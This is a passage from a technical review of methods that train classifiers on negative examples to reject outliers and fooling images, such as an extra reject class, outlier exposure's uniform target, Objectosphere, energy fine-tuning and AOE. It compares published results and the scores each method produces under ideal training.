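However, the held-out images complicate this explanation. The MNIST networks also distinguished old CPPN images from digits almost perfectly, but they failed to reject the images that the next search produced. For the explanation to hold, AlexNet must have learned a general rule about CPPN images while LeNet learned narrower ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not run a test like the PicBreeder one on MNIST, so their results don't show whether this happened.

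Another possibility is that the search already had more trouble fooling the original network on ImageNet than on MNIST, so an obstacle that barely slowed it on MNIST might stop it on ImageNet. Against the original LeNet, it reached 99.99% confidence within 200 generations, but against the original AlexNet it reached only 88.1% after 5,000. It did especially badly on cats and dogs, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network might be harder to fool on these animals because it had trained on so many images of them. They also pointed out that, because of softmax, an image can get a high score for one breed only if it gets low scores for all the similar ones.

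The size of the search matters for the same reason. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), a recent re-implementation, puts the original CPPN search at about 2,000 evaluations per ImageNet class. Raising this to 50,000 increased the median confidence of an ordinary AlexNet from 90.81% to 99.15%. The retrained AlexNet's median of 11.7% shows that it had become much harder to fool, but a longer search might have found many more images that it classified with high confidence.

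Nguyen and colleagues also stopped after one round on ImageNet. Training the second AlexNet took about ten days on one graphics processor, so 15 rounds would have taken months. We do not know whether the median would have fallen again with more rounds or risen, as it did after networks 4 and 7 on MNIST.

They also did not try other kinds of search against the retrained AlexNet. The search over individual pixels had already produced static that fooled the original network. Gradient ascent, which uses the network's weights to calculate how to change every pixel to raise the probability of a class, had also fooled it, quickly reaching a probability of 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable images. Learning to recognize the style of CPPN images would not obviously help a network reject static or the results of gradient ascent.

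### Why a new search can succeed

The extra class always consists of images that fooled earlier networks, while the search looks for images that fool the current one. Suppose a digit classifier mistakes two unrelated patterns for a 1, with 99.9% confidence for a row of bars and 99% for a ladder. MAP-Elites stores only the highest-scoring image for each class, so a search that finds both returns the bars. The next network learns to reject the bars. If it still classifies the ladder as a 1 with 99% confidence, the next search can return the ladder.

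Retraining can also change which images fool the network. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights chose the same class for 64.4% of the images evolved against one of them, but both gave at least 99% confidence to only 6.1%. Fooling images are therefore partly specific to one network. Even without an extra class, a newly trained network would be less confident about many of the old fooling images and could be fooled by different ones.

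Machado, Correia and Romero (2014), in *Improving Face Detection*, used a similar loop on face detectors. They evolved pictures from mathematical formulas, added those that a detector mistook for faces to its negative examples, and retrained the detector. Averaged over 30 repetitions, retraining reduced false alarms on two sets of ordinary photographs by about 25%, while reducing the number of faces found by less than 1%. They ran only one round, but predicted that further rounds would force the search to concentrate on different weaknesses.

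Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) found the same gap between old and new attacks with slightly altered photographs. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes a network's answer, and retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50,000 altered photographs with their correct labels. The retrained classifier correctly labeled 90.13% of held-out altered photographs, but a new attack still succeeded 99% of the time. They attributed this to the attack's access to the retrained network's gradients. An attacker may not need gradients, however, since the evolutionary search in the MNIST experiment used only the network's outputs.

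### Later experiments on larger networks

In the closest replication, Gupta and colleagues repeated both of the original evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image. It repeatedly gives a random value to one colour channel of a random pixel and keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises. SPOOF produced near-certain predictions from images in which fewer than 4% of the pixels had changed.

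They then added a 1,001st class, with 10,000 fooling images for training, and ran the searches again. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Network | CPPN images | Evolved static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

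Only ResNet-50 became much harder to fool, and only with evolved static. SPOOF could still fool retrained networks, but it had three times as many evaluations after retraining as before, so its figures don't show that retraining made the networks worse.

AlexNet's improvement on CPPN images was small compared with the drop to 11.7% in the original experiment, most likely because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. A final layer can separate fooling images from photographs only if the earlier layers already represent them differently, so the replication is a weak test of full retraining. No later study appears to have retrained all the layers of a modern ImageNet classifier on evolved fooling images, let alone for several rounds.

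In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) tested an extra class on CIFAR-10 using images from a generator they had trained, a network that turns a photograph and some noise into a visibly distorted picture. The retrained classifier put about 95% of held-out distorted pictures in the extra class, but between 27% and 58% of the generator's pictures escaped that class, depending on how long the generator had trained. Ding and colleagues concluded that the generator produces different kinds of picture at different stages of its training, so learning one kind gives limited protection against the others. Their way of counting favours the attack, however, because a picture counted as a success even if the classifier correctly named the object in the original photograph, and the distorted pictures keep some of the originals' colours and shapes.

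One way to keep up with changing fooling images is to search for them during training instead of waiting for the next round. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP scores each of their fooling images as a good match for many unrelated captions. At every training step, they showed the model a noise image and the current fooling image, both paired with a special label for meaningless inputs. They then ran one step of the search to adapt the fooling image to the updated model.

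After one pass through ImageNet's training photographs, the model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image. Despite these thousands of small training rounds, Freiberger and colleagues then ran a new search from scratch and found an image that scored about as well as real photographs do with their correct captions. But the training used a very low learning rate and followed only one fooling image as it changed, so it covered little of the variety that a new search could reach.

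## Training for evenly spread predictions on outliers

The other way to use negative examples adds no new class. It trains the network to give each of the K real classes equal probability when the input is an outlier. For example, a classifier of lions, buses and teapots should give each class a probability of one third for a picture of static. This even distribution is called the uniform target. The network still has no output for "none of these", so rejecting an image requires a threshold on a detection score, usually the confidence.

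### The loss and its gradient

The loss on an outlier x is the cross-entropy between the uniform target and the network's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)$$

Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the real images, plus a weight λ times the average outlier loss on the training outliers. The outlier loss is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K, where it equals log K, or 1.10 for three classes.

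Softmax gives log p_k = z_k − log(e^{z₁} + … + e^{z_K}), so the loss in terms of the logits is

$$L_{\text{out}} = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right) - \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_K}{K}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is p_k, and the derivative of the second is 1/K. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

Training lowers the logit of any class that has more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others. For the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0, one step of size 1 has this effect:

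| Output | Logit | Probability | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 4 | 93.6% | −0.60 | 85.7% |
| Bus | 1 | 4.7% | +0.29 | 10.4% |
| Teapot | 0 | 1.7% | +0.32 | 3.9% |

The loss falls from 2.40 to 1.88, and two more steps lower the probability of lion to 61%. With this loss, the changes to the three logits always add up to zero because the probabilities and the targets both sum to one. Training with it therefore closes the gaps between logits without changing their average. Three logits of 10 give the same minimum loss as three logits of −10.

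### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues made this approach widely known in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. They took the uniform target from earlier work by Kimin Lee and colleagues, but applied it to large collections of real photographs instead of images from a generator.

The training outliers for classifiers of small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. Those for classifiers of larger images came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of the image networks after ordinary training, using ten epochs (passes through the labelled training set) and λ = 0.5.

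They removed the test outliers from the training outliers and chose λ using a separate third group, which included uniform noise, averages of two photographs and photographs with shuffled tiles. The table gives FPR95, here the share of real images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the outliers, averaged over eight or nine kinds of test outlier.

| Classifier | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
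|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of outlier. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on noise with only two possible values per pixel, but only from 43.5% to 28.0% on photographs from CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on photographs from CIFAR-10, going from 64.9% to 62.1%. The scene classifier did not improve on scenes from 69 categories outside Places365.

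Some meaningless images remained hard to detect. The Tiny ImageNet classifier went from 79.4% to 0.0% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 72.6% to 45.4% on Gaussian noise. Much of the remaining trouble with noise came from the detection score. Confidence uses only the largest probability, while the uniform target applies to all of them, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the outlier loss itself as the score. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and another gets 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%. Both have the same confidence, but the loss is 1.16 for the first and 2.77 for the second. The second image is more likely to be real, because the network gives one class almost no probability.

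With this score, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. Average FPR95 fell from 14.0% to 7.5% for that classifier and from 28.2% to 19.6% for the Places365 classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved by only half a percentage point, which fits Hendrycks and colleagues' observation that the choice of score matters most when there are many classes.

Outlier exposure also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of real images and outliers, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong. For CIFAR-10, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because confidence cannot fall below 1/K with K classes. Rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which is zero for an even prediction, reduced the gap to 6.7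 points.

### Text classifiers and density models

The same loss works for text. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned three text classifiers for two epochs with λ = 1, using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. At a threshold that caught 90% of the test outliers, the share of real texts wrongly flagged fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions, and from 74.9% to about 26% for film reviews.

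A density model estimates how probable a whole image is, so it has no classes over which to spread its predictions. Its detection score is the negative log-probability per pixel, which should be higher for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a density model, on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to its training photographs. Its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing.

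They fine-tuned it with a margin loss on pairs of one real image and one outlier:

$$\max\{0,\; n + \ell(x_{\text{in}}) - \ell(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

Here ℓ is the negative log-probability of the whole image and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero only if the outlier scores at least one unit per pixel higher than the real image. If the real image scores 3.5 per pixel and the outlier 2.5, the loss is 2 per pixel. After two epochs, the AUROC on house numbers was 75.8%, and the average over eight kinds of outlier had risen from 65.8% to 83.7%. The model still detected house numbers poorly, since catching 95% of them meant also flagging 86.9% of the real photographs.

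### Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses

Dhamija and colleagues published the uniform-target loss in the same year, under the name Entropic Open-Set loss. They also examined how it affects the network's features, the numbers in the last hidden layer. If the last layer has no constant terms, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so features of zero give logits of zero and equal probabilities for all classes. Shortening the feature vector without changing its direction then lowers the confidence. If an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0, halving its features reduces the confidence from 93.6% to 73.6%, and dividing them by ten reduces it to 41.5%.

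In an ordinary digit classifier, Dhamija and colleagues found that unfamiliar characters already had shorter feature vectors than digits. Their second loss, Objectosphere, strengthens this tendency by adding a penalty to the first:

$$\lambda \times \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a real image} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

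F(x) is the feature vector, and ξ is the minimum length required of a real image's feature vector. With ξ = 50, a real image whose vector has length 40 adds 100λ to the loss, one with length 60 adds nothing, and an outlier with length 3 adds 9λ.

The penalty removes a weakness of the uniform target. A long feature vector can also give equal logits, for example if it is orthogonal to every class's weight vector, but a small turn towards one class would then raise the confidence sharply. With the penalty, only a zero feature vector minimizes the loss on an outlier.

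In practice, the uniform target alone produced most of this effect. With ordinary training, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. The Entropic Open-Set loss changed these to 50.1 and 1.5, and Objectosphere changed them to 76.8 and 2.2.

### The objection that an extra class needs one region

Dhamija and colleagues preferred these losses because they objected that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, where the extra logit is the largest. A letter that resembles a 3 and one that resembles a 7 both have to end up there, even if they have little in common. With the uniform target, each letter can keep some of the features it shares with a digit, as long as they are weak. Dhamija and colleagues also suggested that the network might then use less of its capacity to learn features specific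 to outliers.

They tested this on a digit classifier with only two features, using Latin letters as training outliers and Devanagari characters as unseen outliers. They also trained a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features on CIFAR-10, using half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as training outliers. The unseen outliers were the other half of those categories and the SVHN house numbers. The table shows the share of real images that each network both accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unseen outliers.

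| Training | Digits against Devanagari | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |

The extra class was far behind on digits but roughly level on photographs. On house numbers, both the extra class and ordinary training beat the Entropic Open-Set loss at every threshold reported. The extra class also beat Objectosphere at the strictest and loosest of the four thresholds. Objectosphere led at all four only when Dhamija and colleagues used confidence multiplied by feature length as the score, which raised the last two figures in its row to 43.3% and 54.5%.

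The number of features may explain the difference. Objectosphere also sends all outliers to one place, the origin, but the origin borders the region of every class. With two features and no constant terms, an extra class occupies a wedge that borders only two digits, so the features of a letter resembling any other digit have to move a long way. With 1,024 features, one region can border every class, which makes the objection much weaker.

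*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, the real classes were dogs, the training outliers were other four-legged animals, and the unseen outliers included vehicles and food. When 1% of the unseen outliers were wrongly accepted, the networks accepted and correctly classified 31.9% of the dogs after ordinary training, 36.5% with an extra class and 40.8% with the uniform target. In a harder experiment, both the real classes and the training outliers were hunting dogs, and the unseen outliers were other four-legged animals. The figures fell to 18.9%, 14.7% and 23.1%, so the extra class did worse than ordinary training.

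The uniform target did better in the comparison, but the networks also differed in class weighting. Bisgin and colleagues weighted the classes to balance them when training with an extra class, but not when training with the uniform target.

On these unseen outliers, using a better score helped an ordinary network at least as much as training on negative examples did. When Bisgin and colleagues used the largest logit instead of the confidence, the ordinary network reached 50.3% in the first experiment and 28.0% in the second. The network trained with the uniform target reached 49.6% and 26.6%.

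### Energy-based fine-tuning

The largest logit is useful because it reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards and the uniform target leaves free. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, based both a detection score and a training loss on this level. Their score is the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

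Energy is low when at least one logit is high. The logits 4, 1 and 0 and the logits −4, −7 and −8 both give a confidence of 93.6%, but their energies are −4.1 and 3.9. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of almost 100% on a CIFAR-10 test photograph and 99% on a house number, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, replacing confidence with energy reduced the average FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, from 51.0% to 33.0%.

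Fine-tuning widens this difference in energy. Liu and colleagues added two penalties to the usual cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

$$\max\left(0,\; E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\left(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}})\right)^2$$

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, so the loss penalizes real images with energy above −23 and outliers with energy below −5. In the example above, the penalty is about 139 for the photograph and 4.5 for the house number, so training at first mainly raises the logits of real images. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, much like the loss for the density model. With that loss, the energies could keep drifting even when their difference had settled, and training with two margins was more stable.

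These penalties do not force predictions to be evenly spread. An outlier with logits of 4, −5 and −5 has an energy of −4.0 and incurs no penalty, although the network's confidence that it is a lion is 99.98%. A system fine-tuned this way has to use energy to reject inputs, because its confidence may still be high on meaningless images.

With the same training outliers and settings, Liu and colleagues measured an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 58.1% and 47.6%. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers for CIFAR-10 and found that outlier exposure did better, at 13.8% against 18.2% for energy fine-tuning. It also did better on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at 61.9% against 66.9%. So the advantage of energy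 fine-tuning seems to depend on the data and settings.

On ImageNet, two scores computed from the network's features, which need no outliers or retraining, did better than either method, with FPR95s of 48.6% and 49.5%. Shen and colleagues concluded that training on outliers should also act on the features instead of the outputs. Their method, RecOE, learns one small set of directions that reconstructs the features of real images well and another that does so for outliers, then compares the two reconstruction errors. Its FPR95 was 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet.

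### Whether an even prediction asks too much

A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. The uniform target still assigns all three classes equal probability. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the result over-softening in *AOE*. By the gradient above, a step of size η shrinks the gap between two logits z_i and z_j by η(p_i − p_j). In the example with logits of 4, 1 and 0, one step of size 1 reduces the gap between lion and bus from 3 to 2.11.

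Wan and colleagues argue that shrinking the gaps on outliers helps at first but eventually makes outliers harder to separate from real images. They prove an upper bound on the difference in average confidence between the two groups. This bound limits how good the separation can be but doesn't show that it gets worse, so their argument depends mainly on their experiments.

Their remedy replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. T is above 1 and is learned during training. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a target of 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. One step towards this target lowers the lion logit by 0.20, compared with 0.60 for the uniform target. Another loss term pulls the softened prediction towards uniform, so that the target does not simply copy a confident mistake.

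AOE's target changes with the prediction, so AOE mainly slows the movement towards an even prediction. For any fixed temperature above 1, a prediction equals its softened copy only if all the logits are equal. The learned temperature settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell towards the end of training, which further weakened the push towards an even prediction.

The table compares FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) for the better of two ways of training AOE. Near outliers are photographs from similar but unfamiliar classes, while far outliers include textures and, for the CIFAR classifiers, handwritten digits and house numbers.

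| Classifier and outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE improved on outlier exposure in every row, but usually by less than three percentage points. The one large gain was on far outliers for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. With a WideResNet, outlier exposure reached 36.3% and AOE lowered this to 35.0%. Replacing the uniform target with random soft labels also lowered the ResNet-18's figure, to 50.2%, a reduction about half as large as AOE's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding a strictly uniform target, whether or not the labels reflect real similarities.

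On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier exposure itself helped little. LogitNorm and T2FNorm, which change ordinary training without using outliers, accepted about 25% of the far outliers, fewer than outlier exposure or AOE did.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE helps less when the training outliers have little in common with the real classes, because the softened prediction is then nearly uniform. Static has no true resemblance to a truck or a cat, so over-softening is mainly a concern for unfamiliar objects.

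### The cost in ordinary accuracy

All these methods could make a network worse at classifying real images, but most experiments found only a small loss of accuracy. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%, partly because they had chosen λ to keep the effect negligible. Training from scratch with outliers lowered the error to 4.26% and reduced FPR95 from 9.5% to 6.2%, but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

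Energy fine-tuning changed the error by similarly small amounts. Liu and colleagues reported that the error fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned each network only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Wan and colleagues repeated their training runs and found that outlier exposure cost a little accuracy on all three datasets. AOE lost less on the two CIFAR datasets and gained slightly on ImageNet-200:

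| Classifier | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% | 76.90% |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 85.78% | 86.49% |

The loss of accuracy can be larger. In Bisgin and colleagues' experiment with hunting dogs, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.4% with the uniform target and to 65.6% with an extra class. DOE, a variant of outlier exposure that makes its training outliers harder, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 to 79.9% in Wan and colleagues' comparison.

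Shen and colleagues' ImageNet results seem to show a large gain in accuracy instead, from 68.7% to 75.9% with outlier exposure. However, fine-tuning also trained the network on labelled photographs for four more epochs than the original network. In another of their experiments, retraining only the last layer on labelled photographs, without using outliers in its loss, raised accuracy to 71.1%, so the outliers cannot account for the whole gain.

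Accuracy also doesn't measure how many real images a detector rejects, because it is based on the most probable class whether or not the score passes the threshold. After outlier exposure, catching 95% of the outliers with Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier still meant rejecting 38.5% of real images, a far larger figure than the change in its error rate.

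## Whether the extra class and the uniform target differ

The extra class and the uniform target can use the same training outliers, and early comparisons disagreed about which works better. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outlier exposure with a reject class and found the resulting detectors "not as competitive" as classifiers trained with the uniform target, but they gave no figures. Dhamija and colleagues also argued against an extra class, on the grounds that it forces all outliers into one region of feature space.

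### Results in favour of an extra class

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021). They added 100,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to the CIFAR training sets, labelled them all as an abstention class, and trained with ordinary cross-entropy. They used the probability of that class as the detection score. The table compares their FPR95 (here the share of real images wrongly flagged) with the published figures for outlier exposure. Their own figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

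| Classifier and outliers | Outlier exposure | Abstention class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN scenes | 12.1% | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Places365 scenes | 17.3% | 0.2% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 42.9% | 40.5% ± 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes | 57.5% | 9.3% ± 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Places365 scenes | 49.8% | 23.4% ± 5.3 |
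| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 13.3% ± 14.7 |

The abstention class was far better on scenes. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the results on house numbers and noise varied too much between runs to show which method was better, though outlier exposure had the higher average AUROC on both. With a larger network, the results on noise varied much less, at 0.7% ± 0.8.

Results on text were mixed. With restaurant reviews as outliers, the abstaining classifier of film reviews flagged 0.1% of real texts, while outlier exposure flagged 11.3%. With image captions as outliers, the abstaining classifier flagged 70.9% and outlier exposure flagged 33.0%.

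The comparison favoured the abstention class in two ways. Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the published figures for outlier exposure, which came from fine-tuning rather than the more effective training from scratch. They also left out the tests of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and vice versa, which had been the hardest for outlier exposure.

### What an ideal network would predict

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods by working out what each would produce with unlimited data and perfect training. For an input x drawn from the training mixture of real images and outliers, let p be the probability that x is a real image, c_k the probability that it belongs to class k if it is real, and m the largest c_k.

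An ideal network with an extra class gives each real class the probability p·c_k and the extra class 1 − p. This leads to two possible detection scores, one from the extra class's output and one from the largest output for a real class:

$$s_1 = 1 - p_{K+1} = p \qquad\qquad s_2 = \max_{k \le K}\, p_k = pm$$

With the uniform target, the network has to make a single prediction for x, although the target for such an input is sometimes a class label and sometimes 1/K for every class. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target. The target is class k with probability p·c_k, and it is the uniform one with probability 1 − p, so the ideal prediction and its confidence are

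$$p_k = p\,c_k + \frac{1-p}{K} \qquad\qquad s_3 = p\left(m - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}$$

The weight λ on the outlier loss acts here as the ratio of outliers to real images in the mixture.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks inputs, so these differences matter only if they change the ranking. They can, as two inputs to a ten-class network show:

| Input | p | m | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
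|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.189 | 0.268 |

Input A might be a blurred animal that could belong to several classes. Input B is probably an outlier, but if it is real, it is almost certainly a truck. The scores s₁ and s₂ both rank A as more likely to be real. The score s₃ ranks B higher because it equals s₂ plus (1 − p)/K, which adds 0.079 to B's score but only 0.050 to A's. This term is at most 1/K, so it matters less when there are many classes. With 100 classes and the same p and m, s₃ would be 0.205 for A and 0.197 for B.

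s₃ can fail completely in extreme cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as the training outliers. Half of the photographs show the national side, and the other half show the common side, which is the same for every country. If there are 20 countries, the best prediction for the common side is 5% for each, which is also the uniform target for a poker chip. A threshold on s₃ that accepts 95% of the coins would therefore accept every chip. An extra class avoids this problem because an ideal network gives it a probability of 0% for a coin and 100% for a chip. The score s₂ also works, at 5% for the common side and 0% for a chip.

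Energy fine-tuning, like the uniform target, adds no output, but its ideal score ranks inputs exactly as s₁ does. Its two penalties pull the energy towards m_in for real images and m_out for outliers, so the ideal energy is the weighted average p·m_in + (1 − p)·m_out. With Liu and colleagues' margins of −23 and −5, this is −5 − 18p, or −14 for A and −8.8 for B. The ideal energy depends only on p, so the classes don't affect the ranking.

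### A matched experiment

To test these predictions, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks of the same design with the same schedule, data augmentation and training outliers, which came from the photograph collection OpenImages. The exceptions were the energy networks, which were fine-tuned on outliers for only ten epochs. For the extra class, they computed all three scores from the same trained network, so they could separate the effect of the score from that of the loss. The tables give FPR95, which here is the share of outliers accepted. The means are taken over seven kinds of unseen outlier for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

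| CIFAR-10 classifier | Mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.01% | 47.87% | 60.43% |
| Uniform target (s₃) | 15.20% | 9.58% | 54.05% |
| Extra class, s₁ | 18.83% | 2.36% | 72.00% |
| Extra class, s₂ | 16.52% | 7.51% | 55.16% |
| Extra class, s₃ | 16.63% | 7.69% | 55.19% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.59% | 10.39% | 65.60% |

| CIFAR-100 classifier | Mean | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
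|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.57% | 75.50% | 80.55% |
| Uniform target (s₃) | 35.03% | 47.36% | 84.64% |
| Extra class, s₁ | 31.14% | 11.58% | 93.94% |
| Extra class, s₂ | 33.32% | 37.06% | 84.50% |
| Extra class, s₃ | 33.36% | 37.27% | 84.51% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 35.91% | 39.48% | 92.76% |

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100 photographs, switching from s₁ to s₂ lowered the extra class's FPR95 from 72.00% to 55.16% without changing the network. With s₃, the two losses differed by about one percentage point. Over five training runs, the mean for the CIFAR-10 classifier was 15.5% ± 0.3 with the uniform target and 16.0% ± 0.6 with the extra class and s₂, a difference that could be due to chance. With s₁ instead of s₂, the mean was 19.2% ± 0.3, which is clearly worse.

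The score s₁ was weak at rejecting photographs similar to the real images, where it did worse than an ordinary network trained without outliers. It measures only whether an image looks more like the real images or more like the training outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source, so a CIFAR-100 photograph can easily be scored as more like CIFAR-10 than like OpenImages. The other two scores also use m, which is often low for an unfamiliar object because it does not clearly match any class.

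s₁ was the best score on house numbers, which gave it the lowest mean FPR95 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. However, its AUROC there was 88.4%, below the uniform target's 90.4%. Which method does better therefore depends on the measure as well as on the outliers.

These results may explain most of the original dispute. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested s₁ on house numbers, scenes and noise, which it rejects well, but not on the similar photographs that it tends to accept.

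Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged the FPR95 over five combinations of real images and training outliers, including a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animal. The averages were 19.5% for the uniform target, 19.3% for the extra class with s₁ and 19.6% with s₂, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. They concluded that no method was clearly best, but recommended s₂, which works in the coin example and does not rely on p alone, as the safest choice for an unknown situation.

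### Outlier weight and unequal classes

The loss that Thulasidasan and colleagues used for the extra class has an outlier weight fixed at one, and they counted not having to tune it as an advantage. Neither this weight nor the share of outliers in training affects an ideal network's ranking by s₁, but either can change the ranking by s₂ or s₃. If outliers were ten times rarer in the earlier example, p would rise to 0.91 for A and 0.73 for B. Then s₂ would be 0.36 for A and 0.65 for B, so B would rank higher.

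The weight λ also mattered in practice when there were many classes. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the mean FPR95 from 52.4% to 35.0% with the uniform target, and from 41.2% to 33.4% with the extra class and s₃. On CIFAR-10, neither method's mean FPR95 changed by more than about two percentage points.

The extra class and the uniform target also differ when some classes have far more training images than others. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls the uniform target an ineffective prior for such data and uses an extra class instead. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested keeping the K outputs but replacing the uniform target's 1/K with each class's share of the training images, although the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

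An extra class also causes problems when the real classes differ in size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023) reports that networks often assign outliers to the largest classes and reject real images from the smallest ones. The second error makes sense because the network trains on only a handful of images from a small class but thousands of varied outliers.

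### Dependence on the training outliers

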